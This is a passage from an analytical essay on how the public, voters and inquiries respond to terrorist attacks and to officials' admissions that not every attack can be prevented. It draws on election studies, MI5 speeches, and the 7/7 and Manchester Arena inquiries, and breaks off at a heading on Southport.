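Yet every health service limits what it will spend to save a patient, and most people live with this without much protest. Tetlock argues that they prefer not to look closely. They accept a trade-off as long as officials describe it vaguely or in moral language, but become angry when somebody spells out the exchange of lives for money. Opposition also softens when officials present a taboo trade-off as a tragic one, for example by explaining that the money will save other patients.

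British officials have generally avoided the taboo when talking about terrorism. Parker weighed freedom, which many people also hold sacred, against the risk of attacks, and McCallum weighed that risk against threats from other states, which also endanger lives. Neither mentioned money, although a larger budget would have made both choices easier. HSE does put a price on preventing a death, but it applies the figure to future industrial accidents, whose victims nobody can yet identify.

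Tetlock's work suggests that a minister who applied such a figure to terrorism would face anger, even if the public had lived comfortably with the same level of risk for years. She might reduce that anger by saying the money could save more people elsewhere, for example by paying for ambulances, but she would still have to explain to a bereaved family why she had made the calculation.

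## How do voters and the public react when an attack succeeds?

Terrorist attacks change people's political views, but usually by less than the news coverage might suggest. The best overall evidence is Amélie Godefroidt's meta-analysis, *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens’ Political Attitudes*, which pooled the results of 326 studies of more than 400,000 people in about 30 countries.

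Godefroidt found that people exposed to terrorism, or worried or angry about it, were more hostile to outsiders such as Muslims and immigrants, more conservative, and more supportive of their nation and its leaders. Political scientists call the rise in support for leaders the rally effect. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the correlation was about 0.13 for hostility and for conservatism, and 0.09 for rallying. To illustrate the size, she calculates that someone who rated the Republican Party at 50 out of 100 would typically move to about 57.

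Even these averages probably overstate the effect of attacks. Many of the studies asked people about terrorism and immigrants in the same survey, and some respondents may have worried about terrorism because they already disliked immigrants. For hostility to outsiders, the correlation was 0.17 in these surveys but only 0.09 in experiments. It was also much smaller when at least a day passed between the two measurements.

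The rally effect is largely American, with a correlation of 0.155 in the United States, 0.053 in most other places and practically zero in Israel. Studies of the attacks of 11 September 2001 found an effect more than three times as large as other studies did. President Bush's approval rating rose from around 50 per cent to over 80 after those attacks. In Europe, much of the evidence comes from unusual cases such as the 2015 attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo, according to *Do jihadist terrorist attacks cause changes in institutional trust* (Naegel, Nivette and Czymara, 2024). A European leader therefore has little reason to expect a similar rise in approval.

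### Madrid, 2004

On 11 March 2004, three days before a general election, Islamist terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid and killed nearly 200 people. The governing conservative Popular Party had led most polls but lost the election. The Socialists won 11 million votes and 164 seats, against nearly 10 million votes and 148 seats for the Popular Party, according to the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank.

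The polls could have been wrong, or the Socialists might have been catching up anyway. Researchers who surveyed voters after the election reached contradictory conclusions. Montalvo (2011), in *Voting after the Bombings*, instead looked for people whom the bombs could not have influenced, and found them among Spaniards living abroad, who had already voted. He compared the change in their votes since the previous election, in 2000, with the change among voters in Spain:

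effect = (change in Spain, 2000 to 2004) − (change abroad, 2000 to 2004)

If the two groups' voting would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the difference between them is the effect of the bombings. Montalvo concluded that this effect was large enough to have made the Popular Party lose the election.

The weak point of this comparison is its assumption that, without the bombings, the votes of Spaniards abroad and at home would have shifted in the same way. Spaniards abroad followed a different campaign, and any swing at home in the last few days before the election would look like an effect of the bombs. Other work comparing early and late voters has found only mild evidence that the bombings hurt the government.

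Montalvo's method also cannot separate the effect of the bombings from that of the government's response. Ministers blamed the Basque separatist group ETA, and kept doing so as evidence pointed to Islamists. They had a motive, because the governing party was known for being tough on ETA, whereas an Islamist attack would remind voters that it had supported the invasion of Iraq, which most Spaniards opposed. On the eve of the election, crowds gathered outside the party's offices to demand the truth. Yet the political scientist Peter Dinesen and the sociologist Mads Jæger found that Spaniards' trust in their political institutions rose after the bombings. Many people seem to have rallied behind the state and then voted out the governing party.

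Spain's earlier experience with ETA suggests that an attack need not greatly raise or lower support for the government. *Using a natural experiment to estimate the electoral consequences of terrorist attacks* covers eight ETA attacks between 1989 and 1997 that happened while a survey was under way. People interviewed after an attack were more likely to say they would vote than those interviewed before it, but no more likely to support the governing party.

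### Theresa May after Manchester

On 22 May 2017, seventeen days before a British general election, an Islamist suicide bomber attacked a concert at the Manchester Arena. The British Election Study, a long-running academic survey, also happened to be under way at the time. It had interviewed about 16,400 people in the previous two and a half weeks, and it interviewed another 17,000 before polling day.

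In *The Curious Case of Theresa May*, Holman, Merolla and Zechmeister (2022) compared people interviewed before and after the bombing. May, the prime minister, seemed ideally placed to gain public support after an attack, since she led the right-wing Conservative Party and had spent six years as home secretary. But people interviewed after the bombing rated her 0.35 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10, and were about 5 percentage points less likely to prefer her as prime minister to Jeremy Corbyn, the Labour leader. Corbyn's rating rose by 0.4 points. Using a second method that included earlier rounds of the survey, the researchers found a smaller fall for May, of about 0.13 points.

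Holman and colleagues attribute the missing rally to May's gender. They argue that voters associate strong leadership with men, particularly when they feel threatened. Many of the people surveyed had answered questions about women's roles and equality in earlier rounds, and May's rating fell more than three times as much among those with the most negative views of women as among those with the most positive. In a 2012 experiment, when she was home secretary, Britons who read about terrorism rated her 7 points higher out of 100 than those who did not, and other politicians gained about as much. So voters apparently reacted against having a woman in the top job, rather than against May herself or women in politics generally.

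The row over May's social care policy could also explain this result. Her manifesto, published on 18 May, proposed making more elderly people pay for their care, which opponents called the "dementia tax". She backed down on 22 May, hours before the bombing, so anyone interviewed after the bombing could also have heard about the retreat. Holman and colleagues found that their result held when they compared only the four days before and after the bombing, but that period includes both the row and May's retreat.

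Voters also had a more direct reason to blame her. Fortune (2017) reported that the three attacks in three months drew attention to her record as home secretary, when she oversaw police cuts. A man with the same record might also have lost support, but the record doesn't explain why people with negative views of women turned against her most.

Holman and colleagues examined approval ratings in 66 countries from 1975 to 2017 to see whether the pattern held elsewhere. Major international terrorist attacks raised the approval of male leaders by 3.1 points in the following quarter. They describe women's approval as falling by 4.3 points, but in their results that figure is the difference between the changes for women and men. The estimated fall for women is about 1.2 points, and it comes from nine quarters under three leaders: May, Margaret Thatcher and Corazon Aquino of the Philippines. This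 gives reason to doubt that women can count on a rally after an attack, but the evidence is too limited to show that attacks lower their approval.

The Conservatives lost their majority in the election even though their share of the vote rose. They did slightly worse in constituencies nearer Manchester, but the link with distance was weak and could have been due to chance.

### Attacks and rockets in Israel

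Israel has had enough attacks for researchers to compare many places and elections. Berrebi and Klor (2008), in *Are Voters Sensitive to Terrorism?*, found that an attack in a town or village within three months of an election raised the right-wing parties' share of the vote there by 1.35 percentage points. A nationwide shift of that size would move one or two of the 120 seats in parliament, which can matter when the two sides are close. In left-leaning places, however, deaths elsewhere in Israel increased support for the left, so voters there seem to have drawn opposite conclusions from local and distant attacks.

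Terrorists choose their targets, so the places they attack may differ from others in ways that also affect voting. Studies of rocket fire from Gaza reduce this problem because the rockets' growing range put towns under threat for reasons that had little to do with local politics. Getmansky and Zeitzoff (2014), in *Terrorism and voting*, found that the right's share of the vote was 2 to 6 percentage points higher in places within range than in places outside it, and concluded that the threat alone was enough to change votes. Elster (2019), in *Rockets and votes*, found instead that the threat alone did not account for the effect. She used property damage claims to measure how heavily each place had been hit, and found that another thousand claims raised the right's share by about 4 points.

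The studies measure support for the right, which was sometimes in government and sometimes in opposition. A shift to the right would help a right-wing government but hurt a left-wing one, so it is not a rally in the usual sense of rising support for whoever is in power. In 1996, for example, suicide bombings probably helped Benjamin Netanyahu defeat the Labour prime minister, Shimon Peres.

Netanyahu was prime minister when Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, and he did not face a general election for three years. His bloc won 64 seats in 2022, reached 68 at its peak, and fell to 53 in October 2026, according to PBS News' *Netanyahu’s party claims Israeli election 'stolen' as results show him losing majority* (2026). But Scheer, Ayyub and Obeid (2026) reported in *Netanyahu survives another day with unexpectedly clear backing of Israeli Jews* that,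 with about 70 per cent of votes counted, he was well ahead of the rival bloc and would probably stay on at least as caretaker.

Sheizaf (2026), in *Why October 7 didn't end Netanyahu's political career*, argues that voters barely punished Netanyahu, and blames the opposition for offering no alternative vision. "Barely" slightly understates the punishment, since he lost his majority. But losing 11 seats is a mild penalty for the deadliest attack in Israel's history, and after three years of war nobody can say how much of the loss was due to the attack.

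### What people did

The psychologist James Rubin and his colleagues telephoned 1,010 Londoners eleven to thirteen days after the bombings on the city's transport network on 7 July 2005. Thirty-one per cent reported substantial stress, and 32 per cent intended to travel less by public transport or into central London. Only about 1 per cent felt they needed professional help.

Seven months later, the researchers reached 574 of the same people. The share reporting substantial stress had fallen to 11 per cent, and 19 per cent said they were travelling less because of the bombings. But 43 per cent still thought their own lives were in danger from terrorism. Many Londoners had evidently resumed their usual travel without deciding it was safe, which is close to what HSE means by tolerating a risk, although some had little choice. The follow-up missed more than 400 of the original respondents, and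 it cannot separate the effect of the bombings from that of the failed attacks of 21 July, the day after the first survey ended.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans stopped flying and some of them drove instead, which may have exposed them to a greater danger. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared road deaths in the following twelve months with the pattern of earlier years and estimated that about 1,500 extra people had died. This is roughly half the number killed in the attacks and about six times the number of passengers and crew on the four hijacked planes.

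His figure is uncertain because nobody recorded which drivers would otherwise have flown. Jenny Su and other psychologists later argued that stress had made Americans drive worse, particularly in the north-east, rather than much more. Longer airport queues may also have put off travellers who were not afraid. Spaniards took fewer trains after the Madrid bombings, but the psychologist Alejandro López-Rousseau found no increase in driving or road deaths. A government that persuades frightened people to keep travelling may save lives, but the number probably depends on how they would travel instead.

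Norway is the best-known case of people uniting after an attack. On 22 July 2011 a far-right extremist, Anders Behring Breivik, bombed the government quarter in Oslo and then shot young people at a Labour Party summer camp on the island of Utøya, killing 77 people in all. Jens Stoltenberg, the Labour prime minister, promised "more democracy, more openness". The sociologist Dag Wollebæk and his colleagues surveyed Norwegians a few months before the attacks and again in August. They found that trust in other people and in institutions had risen, while fear had hardly changed.

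The rise was short-lived. Labour gained about ten points in the polls that summer, but its vote share in September's local elections was only two points higher than four years earlier. Trust seems to have returned to roughly its old level within about a year, and Labour lost office in 2013. Norwegians were unusually trusting before the attack, so the same speech might not have worked elsewhere.

### Heaton Park and Bondi Beach

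Two more recent attacks, both on Jewish communities, brought governments much less sympathy. On 2 October 2025, Yom Kippur, a man drove at people outside the Heaton Park synagogue in Manchester and attacked others with a knife. Two Jewish men died, one of them hit by a police bullet. At a vigil the next day, people in the crowd heckled David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, with shouts of "shame on you". Many British Jews felt the government had tolerated growing antisemitism, including at marches against the war in Gaza. Within three days, Mahmood, the Home Secretary, promised the police wider powers to restrict repeated protests.

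The attack's effect on the government's popularity is hard to judge because the government was already very unpopular. In September, the pollster Ipsos had found that only 13 per cent of Britons were satisfied with the prime minister, Keir Starmer, the lowest it had recorded for any prime minister.

On 14 December 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach in Sydney. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, had won a landslide seven months earlier, so he had more support to lose. In November, Newspoll, a regular survey of Australian voters, had found as many people satisfied as dissatisfied with him. In January, the dissatisfied outnumbered the satisfied by 11 percentage points.

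Much of the criticism concerned what happened before the attack. Arsonists had burned a Melbourne synagogue a year earlier, and the government had not formally responded to a plan its own envoy on antisemitism gave it in July 2025. When Albanese attended a memorial at Bondi a week after the shooting, the crowd booed him.

The argument then moved to whether to hold a royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry. Albanese at first refused, saying it would take too long and could give extremists a platform, and ordered a quicker review of the police and intelligence agencies. Victims' families, Jewish organisations and prominent business and sporting figures kept pressing for one, and on 8 January he agreed. By then the state of New South Wales had limited how many guns a person could own and given the police new powers to restrict protests after a terrorist attack. The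 federal parliament passed its own laws on guns and hate groups later that month.

The main opposition, the conservative Coalition, did not benefit. In the same January poll, the right-wing populist party One Nation moved slightly ahead of it. Voters who turned against the government apparently did not think its usual rivals would have protected them better.

### Why some leaders gain and others lose

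Honesty probably matters a good deal. Spanish ministers made a false claim about the attack when the truth would have hurt them, and voters found out before the election. But the truth also linked the attack to an unpopular war, so an honest government might have lost as well. Stoltenberg had less to hide and faced no national election for two years.

The effect of repeated attacks is easier to test, at least for general attitudes. *Does Islamist Terrorism Still Affect Political Attitudes?*, by Germann, Godefroidt and Mendez, examined 837 estimates of the effects of Islamist terrorism in Western democracies from 2001 onwards. The estimated effects shrank over time, but mainly because so many of the early studies were American. After allowing for this and other differences between the studies, the paper found no clear trend, although many commentators think that the public has become numb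 to Islamist terrorism.

One study compared two attacks at London Bridge, in 2017 and 2019, using answers from tens of thousands of people who had consulted an online voting guide. Both attacks increased support for tougher security and stricter immigration policies by similar amounts, so people had neither grown used to terrorism nor begun to react more strongly to it. Blame may change with repeated attacks, because a government facing its third attack has a record that voters can examine. May had to answer for police cuts, and Albanese for what his government had done in the year since the Melbourne fire.

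In a study of 66 countries, Holman and colleagues found that approval rose after major attacks for leaders of the right and centre but not for those of the left. Yet voters most clearly punished Spain's conservatives, and one of the clearest rises in support was for Norway's left-wing Labour Party. A reputation for toughness seems to give a party a modest advantage that the party's conduct can easily cancel.

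How the targeted group reacts may matter more than researchers have noticed. Of the 326 studies that Godefroidt collected, only 15 focused on minorities. In Norway, the victims at Utøya belonged to the prime minister's own party, so few people could suspect him of not caring about them. Many Jews in Manchester and Sydney had been asking for more protection for months, and took the attacks as proof that nobody had listened. Jews make up less than half a per cent of the population in both Britain and Australia, too few to move a national poll by themselves, so many other Australians must also have turned against Albanese for his ratings to fall as far as they did.

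## What happens to officials who say that some attacks must be expected?

The crowds that heckled Lammy in Manchester and booed Albanese at Bondi were angry about what their governments had failed to do, and neither man had to mention risk to provoke them. So a leader who is booed after saying that some attacks will succeed might have been booed anyway. Several politicians have got into trouble after making such statements, but the heads of MI5 have made them for years and attracted little criticism.

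### Bush and Kerry in 2004

On 30 August 2004, the first day of the Republican convention, NBC broadcast an interview in which President Bush said of the war on terror, "I don't think you can win it." He had recorded the interview two days earlier, according to OODA Loop (2004). According to MSN's transcript, the interviewer, Matt Lauer, first asked whether America could win within four years. Bush replied that he had never said so, and Lauer asked whether it could win at all. Bush gave that answer, then added that America could make people who use terror "less acceptable in parts of the world".

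Democrats criticized Bush at once, even though the last major attack on the United States had been nearly three years earlier. Bush retracted the remark the next day. He told a convention of veterans that "we are winning, and we will win", and told the radio host Rush Limbaugh that he should have been more articulate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Revises Stance on War on Terrorism*. He said he had only meant that this kind of war does not end with a peace treaty. AP described the speech to the veterans as an attempt to contain the political damage. That night his Democratic opponent, John Kerry, told a rally, "We can, we must and we will win the war on terror."

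Most Americans told pollsters that year that they would always have to live with the threat of terrorism, and Bush had said something close to that. But his answer contradicted the promise of victory on which he was running for re-election. His chief of staff, Andrew Card, conceded nearly as much on the day of the retraction, saying he did not expect that "every individual terrorist is eliminated". Card added that America would win, and his concession seems to have bothered nobody.

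Six weeks later the candidates switched roles. Kerry said in a New York Times Magazine profile by Matt Bai that he wanted to get back to a time when terrorists "are not the focus of our lives, but they're a nuisance". He said that, as a former prosecutor, he knew the country would never end prostitution or illegal gambling, but it could reduce organised crime until it no longer threatened the fabric of people's lives. Kerry's goal was very close to that of CONTEST, which has caused hardly any controversy in Britain.

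Bush replied the next day that his goal was "not to reduce terror to some acceptable level of nuisance". His campaign also made a television advertisement that combined Kerry's hope with his examples, so that he seemed to equate terrorists with gamblers and prostitutes. The campaign left out what Kerry had said about reducing the threat, and asked how he could protect Americans when he did not understand the threat. Kerry lost the election by about 2.5 percentage points, and nobody can say how much the advertisement contributed. Since each man had attacked the other for roughly the same admission, their objections were probably more tactical than principled.

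### Obama's "absorb"

In July 2010, two months after a car bomb failed to explode in Times Square, President Obama told the journalist Bob Woodward, "We can absorb a terrorist attack." He added that the government would do everything it could to prevent one, and that the country had absorbed even the attacks of 11 September and come out stronger. Woodward published the interview in his book *Obama's Wars* in September 2010, five weeks before the midterm elections.

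Liz Cheney, the daughter of Bush's vice president, accused Obama of "alarming fatalism". In a statement, her organisation quoted the first sentence of his remark and said that Americans expected their president to do everything possible to defend them. Obama had promised much the same in his second sentence. The row soon faded, and Obama won re-election two years later.

### Valls in Nice

On 14 July 2016 a man drove a lorry into a crowd watching fireworks in Nice and killed 86 people. The next morning Manuel Valls, the French prime minister, said that "France is going to have to live with terrorism". Bennett reports in *French Prime Minister On Nice Terror Attack* that Valls also said the country would never give in.

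Some English-language coverage had Valls saying that France should "learn to live with terrorism". *'Learn to Live With Terrorism' Strikes Some as Good Advice* (Farivar, 2016) includes that version and reports that a Twitter user called the statement "crazy", a conservative website disliked its "defeatist tone", and a political scientist at RAND agreed with it. The change in wording matters because "learn" suggests that people ought to get used to attacks, whereas Valls had predicted that the attacks would continue.

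Two days after that first statement, Valls told a Sunday newspaper that there was no such thing as zero risk and that more lives would be lost. He also argued about who was responsible for this attack. Xinhua's *Terrorism is now part of everyday lives for long period of time* (2016) reports that in the same interview he defended the number of police on duty and pointed out that Christian Estrosi, a former mayor of Nice, could have had the event cancelled if he had the slightest doubt.

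When Valls came to Nice on the Monday for a minute's silence, part of the crowd booed him. People shouted "where were the police", according to Euronews' *French leaders jeered during tribute to Nice victims* (2016), and "Murderer!" and "Resign!", according to The Daily Beast's *French PM Manuel Valls Booed at Nice, France Memorial* (2016). These are complaints about protection, and none refers to living with terrorism. Later that week Rudy Salles, who represented Nice in the National Assembly, told Valls that the booing was wrong but expressed deep anger in the country. He asked why no heavily armed police or soldiers had guarded the pedestrian area, and why nobody had put up concrete barriers like those used for that summer's football championship. Salles did not mention Valls's remark. Valls raised it himself and said he had warned of more attacks because the government owed the French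 the truth, not out of fatalism, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Question au Gouvernement n° 4161*.

Valls had given similar warnings before. In January 2015, a week after the attacks on Charlie Hebdo and a kosher supermarket, he told a special session of the Assembly that France was still under threat, and MPs responded with "thunderous applause", according to The Connexion's *Valls*. DW's *Valls warns of further terrorist attacks* (2015) reported that three days after the Paris attacks that November, he said France would be living with the fear of further attacks for some time.

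The same man, in the same job, had therefore told the country to expect more terrorism within days of each of three attacks. By the third, his government had a record to defend. The main opposition party was fighting over its presidential nomination, which made harsh criticism of the government more attractive, according to a press report republished by CCME, a Moroccan public body. He was also facing a crowd in the city where people had just died, a much harder audience than a chamber of MPs. The remark probably did not cause the booing, though it may have made it louder.

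Valls resigned that December to run for president and lost the Socialist primary. His government was already very unpopular for other reasons, including a bitter fight over labour law.

### Khan's words, used twice

Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, was visiting the United States in September 2016 when a bomb injured about 30 people in New York. He told the Evening Standard that being prepared for such things, being vigilant and supporting the police were "part and parcel of living in a great global city". Headlines shortened this and presented the attacks themselves as part and parcel of city life, but few people took much notice.

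Six months later, on the day of the Westminster attack, Donald Trump Jr, the American president's son, posted a link to one of the old articles with the comment "You have to be kidding me?!" Anyone who did not check the date could have thought Khan had said it after the attack. Several British politicians and journalists rebuked Trump for exploiting the attack. Khan's opponents have kept quoting the phrase, but Londoners re-elected him in 2021 and 2024.

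### What the heads of MI5 say

Jonathan Evans, then head of MI5, went further than any of these politicians in a September 2010 speech, *The threat to national security* (Evans, 2010). He complained that a "zero tolerance" attitude to terrorist risk had spread in Britain over the previous ten years. In his view, people had once accepted that terrorists would sometimes get lucky, but now saw any attack as a "culpable government failure". He called this attitude nonsensical and said it helped the terrorists. "Risk can be managed and reduced but it cannot realistically be abolished", he said. He also admitted that some leads MI5 ranked low might turn out to matter.

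Evans thought that Britain had imported the idea of perfect prevention from the American media. Even if it had, most Americans did not share it. About 60 per cent told pollsters that January that terrorists would always find a way to attack. The reaction to Maudling in 1971 suggests that the British had also been less relaxed about attacks than Evans remembered, at least when a minister raised the subject.

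A politician would take a serious risk by telling the public that it is being nonsensical, but the press mostly reported other parts of the speech. The Daily Star's *MI5 head warns of serious risk of UK terrorist attack* began with the danger of a lethal attack and the release of convicted extremists from prison. 4NI's *Spy Chief Warns Of 'Terror On UK Streets'* (2010) expected criticism only on the grounds that Evans might be seeking money before a government spending review. In 2012 he came close to saying that nobody can win the struggle with terrorists when he described it as close to "a form of stalemate", which he said was normally as much as security could achieve on its own. The Irish Times' *Credible terrorist threat every year, says MI5 head* put the number of plots in its headline instead.

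His successors have repeated the point, sometimes at awkward moments. In *Director General speaks on terrorism, technology and oversight*, a speech given the day after the Charlie Hebdo attack in Paris, Parker (2015) warned that MI5 and its partners could not hope to stop everything. In October 2017, a month after a bomb injured passengers on a London Underground train, he said that attacks sometimes happen because Britain is a free society.

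In *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update 2021*, McCallum (2021) said that it was impossible to get ahead of every strand of threat, and that every decision to investigate one person was in effect a decision not to investigate another. In *Director General Ken McCallum gives latest threat update*, McCallum (2024) admitted that his officers "can't always draw the right deductions from tiny clues". This is harder to admit than a shortage of staff, because it means MI5 may have the right information about an attacker and misread it.

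McCallum's boldest timing was in October 2025, when he said that total security was impossible just two weeks after the attack on the Heaton Park synagogue. The speech, as reprinted by the Hull & Humber Chamber, opens with sympathy for the bereaved and says that this was the kind of act MI5 works hard to prevent, and the admission comes near the end. The BBC's *MI5 operating in new era of terror and state threats, says chief* covered the number of plots stopped and McCallum's frustration when prosecutions do not go ahead.

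In September 2026, for the 25th anniversary of the September 11 attacks, McCallum wrote that the next great shock might already be forming "somewhere we are not yet looking", according to Reuters' *Next 9/11 shock might be being planned where we're not looking* (2026). His annual speech followed in October. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* (2026), the extremism expert Farah Pandith thought he had said too little about algorithms, young people and hate. Adler (2026), in *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat*, was more hostile, but he complained that MI5 was not ready. Neither objected to a security chief saying that he might miss something.

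### Office, timing or wording?

| Speaker | Remark | Time since a recent attack or attempt | Main critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush, 2004 | "I don't think you can win it" | Three years | Democrats |
| Kerry, 2004 | Make terrorists "a nuisance" again | Three years | Bush and his campaign |
| Evans, 2010 | Risk cannot "be abolished" | Five years since the London bombings | Hardly anyone |
| Obama, 2010 | "We can absorb a terrorist attack" | Two months (failed bomb) | Republicans |
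| Valls, 2016 | France will "have to live with terrorism" | Hours | Opposition parties, commentators |
| Khan, 2016 | Being prepared is "part and parcel" of city life | Days, then hours when revived | Donald Trump Jr |
| Parker, 2017 | Attacks happen "because this is a free society" | One month | Hardly anyone |
| McCallum, 2025 | Total security is "impossible" | Two weeks | Hardly anyone |

The backlash fits the timing of elections better than the timing of attacks. Bush and Kerry got into trouble when there had been no major attack at home for three years, while McCallum avoided it two weeks after one. Bush spoke nine weeks before polling day and Kerry about three, when each had an opponent looking for something to use against him. But Khan's case shows that critics can revive an old remark after an attack.

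An opposition party can win votes by discrediting a president but gains very little by discrediting the head of MI5. The press also tends to treat unelected officials' comments as neutral when it would call the same comments from a politician partisan, as the Morning Star's *Spook season with McCallum* (2024) complained. The article objected to McCallum's claims about Russia and Iran, but the same deference probably protects him when he talks about the limits of prevention. That deference did not protect Orde, the former Northern Ireland police chief, when he revived Maudling's phrase in the same year as Evans's speech.

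Orde's trouble suggests that the wording matters too. Evans, Parker and McCallum described something their organisation could not do, and usually added immediately how hard it was trying. "Nuisance", "absorb", "live with" and "part and parcel" describe what everyone else will have to put up with. A bereaved person could easily hear such words as consent to the death from somebody with no right to give it. This fits Tetlock's finding that people tolerate many trade-offs until somebody states them explicitly.

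George W. Bush is the exception, because when he said of the war on terror, "I don't think you can win it", he was acknowledging a limit, without saying that any attacks were acceptable. The remark caused him difficulty because he had promised to win. A British minister who says that some attacks will get through is at least consistent with CONTEST, the UK's counter-terrorism strategy.

The table doesn't show whether office or wording protects officials from criticism, because the three people who escaped it were all heads of MI5 and all described a limit. Careful wording also protects politicians less than it should. Obama, Valls and Khan each added a promise of effort or an appeal for vigilance to the admission, but their critics left that part out, so a minister has to assume that most people will hear only the admission.

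### The remarks nobody remembers

These politicians' remarks are famous because they caused a row, and remarks that caused none are much harder to find. Five days after the Madrid bombings of March 2004, Ken Livingstone, then mayor of London, said it would be miraculous if terrorists never got through to the city. Londoners re-elected him three months later. Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to Bush's father, spoke in 2002 of reducing terrorism to a "horrible nuisance", and few people noticed until Kerry's campaign quoted him in its own defence. Ministers have probably said hundreds of times that no government can guarantee complete security. The chance that any one such remark will damage a politician must therefore be much lower than it seems from the famous cases.

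The officials in the famous cases did not suffer much political damage either. Bush and Obama won their next elections, Khan has won two, and Kerry and Valls had plenty of other reasons to lose. But politicians who expected to suffer for being candid may have kept quiet, so they are also missing from the record, and those who spoke may have been the ones whose careers could withstand it.

An experiment could avoid both problems. Researchers could give each voter one of three versions of a minister's speech, one promising to prevent every attack, one admitting that this is impossible and one calling some attacks tolerable, and then tell half of each group that an attack had happened. The best-known experiments on openness about risk concern vaccines. In 2021 the political scientist Michael Bang Petersen and his colleagues published a study in which more than 13,000 Danes and Americans read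 different descriptions of a Covid-19 vaccine. Openness about the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but raised their trust in the health authorities, while vague reassurance lowered trust and did not make people more willing to take it.

This is some evidence that voters would respect a minister for admitting that the police will miss some plots. But Petersen's volunteers could refuse the vaccine, whereas nobody can opt out of the risk of terrorism. They also judged the authorities before anything had gone wrong, and the public will find a minister's candour hardest to accept after an attack, when they know who died.

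## What do inquiries after an attack treat as failure?

When a government says that it cannot stop every attack, someone has to work out after each one whether it was bad luck or an official's fault. In Britain, committees, coroners, lawyers and judges have done this. They have usually asked whether officials did their jobs badly, and whether the attack would have failed if they had done them well. These are separate questions, because an officer can make a mistake before an attack that nobody could have stopped, or make a sensible decision that lets an attacker through.

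### The London bombings of 7 July 2005

MI5 had come across two of the four London bombers, Mohammad Sidique Khan and Shehzad Tanweer, more than a year before the attack. Early in 2004, its officers photographed and followed them after they met a group planning a fertiliser bomb, but did not fully identify either man. MI5 listed 55 people linked to the plotters and classed 15 of them as essential targets, but Khan and Tanweer were not among the 15.

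Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee asked whether MI5's decisions were reasonable, given what its officers knew and what else they had to do. In 2006 it called the decision not to pursue two of the future 7/7 bombers understandable. It reviewed the case again after the fertiliser plotters' trial made the two men's connection to the plotters public, and said in *Could 7/7 Have Been Prevented?* (2009) that it could not criticise MI5's judgments.

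Lady Justice Hallett, the coroner at the victims' inquests, concluded in May 2011 that the evidence did not show that any failing had caused or contributed to the deaths. But she did find mistakes. MI5 had badly cropped a surveillance photograph of Khan and Tanweer when preparing pictures to show an informant. Hallett recommended better procedures for showing photographs to informants and for recording how officers rank their targets.

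### The attacks of 2017

After four attacks killed 36 people between March and June 2017, MI5 and the police reviewed their own work. The Home Secretary asked the lawyer David Anderson to assess whether the reviewers had asked the right questions and reached suitable conclusions. *Attacks in London and Manchester* (Anderson, 2017) assesses the reviews' nine secret reports, which ran to 1,150 pages and made 126 recommendations. Anderson said it was not his purpose to apportion blame.

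MI5 had been investigating Khuram Butt, one of the London Bridge attackers, for almost two years. It suspended the investigation twice and reopened it a month before the attack. Anderson drew from the case the "unpalatable lesson" that a suspect may be able to hide his plans even when MI5 is investigating him and making sound decisions.

The Manchester case was more troubling. In the months before Salman Abedi bombed the arena, MI5 received two pieces of intelligence about him. According to its own review, officers thought the intelligence concerned innocent activity or ordinary crime. An automated search of closed files had also flagged Abedi for further examination. Officers had arranged to discuss the results on 31 May, but he attacked on 22 May.

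MI5 believed that reopening his case would probably not have uncovered the plot. Anderson offered no view on this, but wrote that the attack might conceivably have been averted "had the cards fallen differently", which makes the outcome sound largely like bad luck.

The reviews led MI5 to promise better use of its data and to share more of what it knew with local police. They also occupied the equivalent of 35 full-time staff for 16 weeks, during one of the busiest periods in MI5's history.

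### The Manchester Arena Inquiry

In *Manchester Arena Inquiry Volume 3* (2023), Sir John Saunders, a retired High Court judge, went further than the earlier reviewers. He had more time and obtained documents they had not found. Unlike Anderson, he also questioned the officers who had handled the intelligence. He heard 14 witnesses in secret over ten days and published as much of their evidence as he thought safe.

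Saunders reasoned that a member of the public who learned that MI5 had relevant information and did nothing about it would probably conclude that something had gone wrong. He set out to discover whether it had.

Saunders found that MI5's account of the intelligence was inaccurate. Witness C, the officer who first assessed it, had wondered at the time whether the first piece might matter to national security. All three officers who handled the second piece thought that the two together might point to terrorism. Witness C thought the second piece might be urgent, but did not discuss it with colleagues straight away or write a report the same day. Because of the delay, MI5 missed the chance to take an investigative step that Saunders thought it should have taken. He did not say publicly what the step was.

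That step could have saved anyone only if four other things had also happened. It would have had to produce useful intelligence, and MI5 would then have had to take Abedi's return from Libya on 18 May very seriously. Officers would have had to follow him unnoticed to the car where he was storing explosives, and then work out what he was doing. The real odds are unknown, but if each of these had an even chance, the chance of all four would have been about 6 per cent.

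Saunders therefore could not find on the balance of probabilities (the civil courts' standard, meaning more likely than not) that the attack would have been prevented. He called the delay part of a "significant missed opportunity" and said there was a realistic possibility that MI5 could have obtained intelligence that led to action stopping the attack.

He thought it was reasonable for MI5 to close Abedi's file in 2014. He thought Abedi should have been referred to Prevent in 2015 or 2016, but that Abedi would probably not have cooperated. He also criticised MI5 for setting too high a threshold for investigating people who came back from Libya.

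One officer told Saunders that the north-west team had been "struggling to cope" and had feared that something would inevitably happen. But MI5's senior witness said that workload had not affected any decision about Abedi, and Saunders agreed, except that it may have indirectly influenced the policy on Libya. So a staff shortage, the usual explanation for leaving some risk in place, does not explain the late report.

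McCallum, the head of MI5, said he was "profoundly sorry" and spoke of a "slim chance" that MI5 had failed to seize (The Irish Times, *MI5 ‘profoundly sorry’*, 2023). *MI5 missed ‘significant’ chance to stop Manchester Arena terror attack, inquiry finds* (Dearden, 2023) described the apology as unprecedented. Less than four months earlier, McCallum had said in his annual speech that MI5 could not stop every plot. Saunders mentioned this view in his conclusions and added that McCallum had not meant it was acceptable for attackers to get through because of mistakes. Survivors and bereaved relatives later brought a claim against MI5, but a tribunal ruled in 2024 that it was too late.

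### Southport

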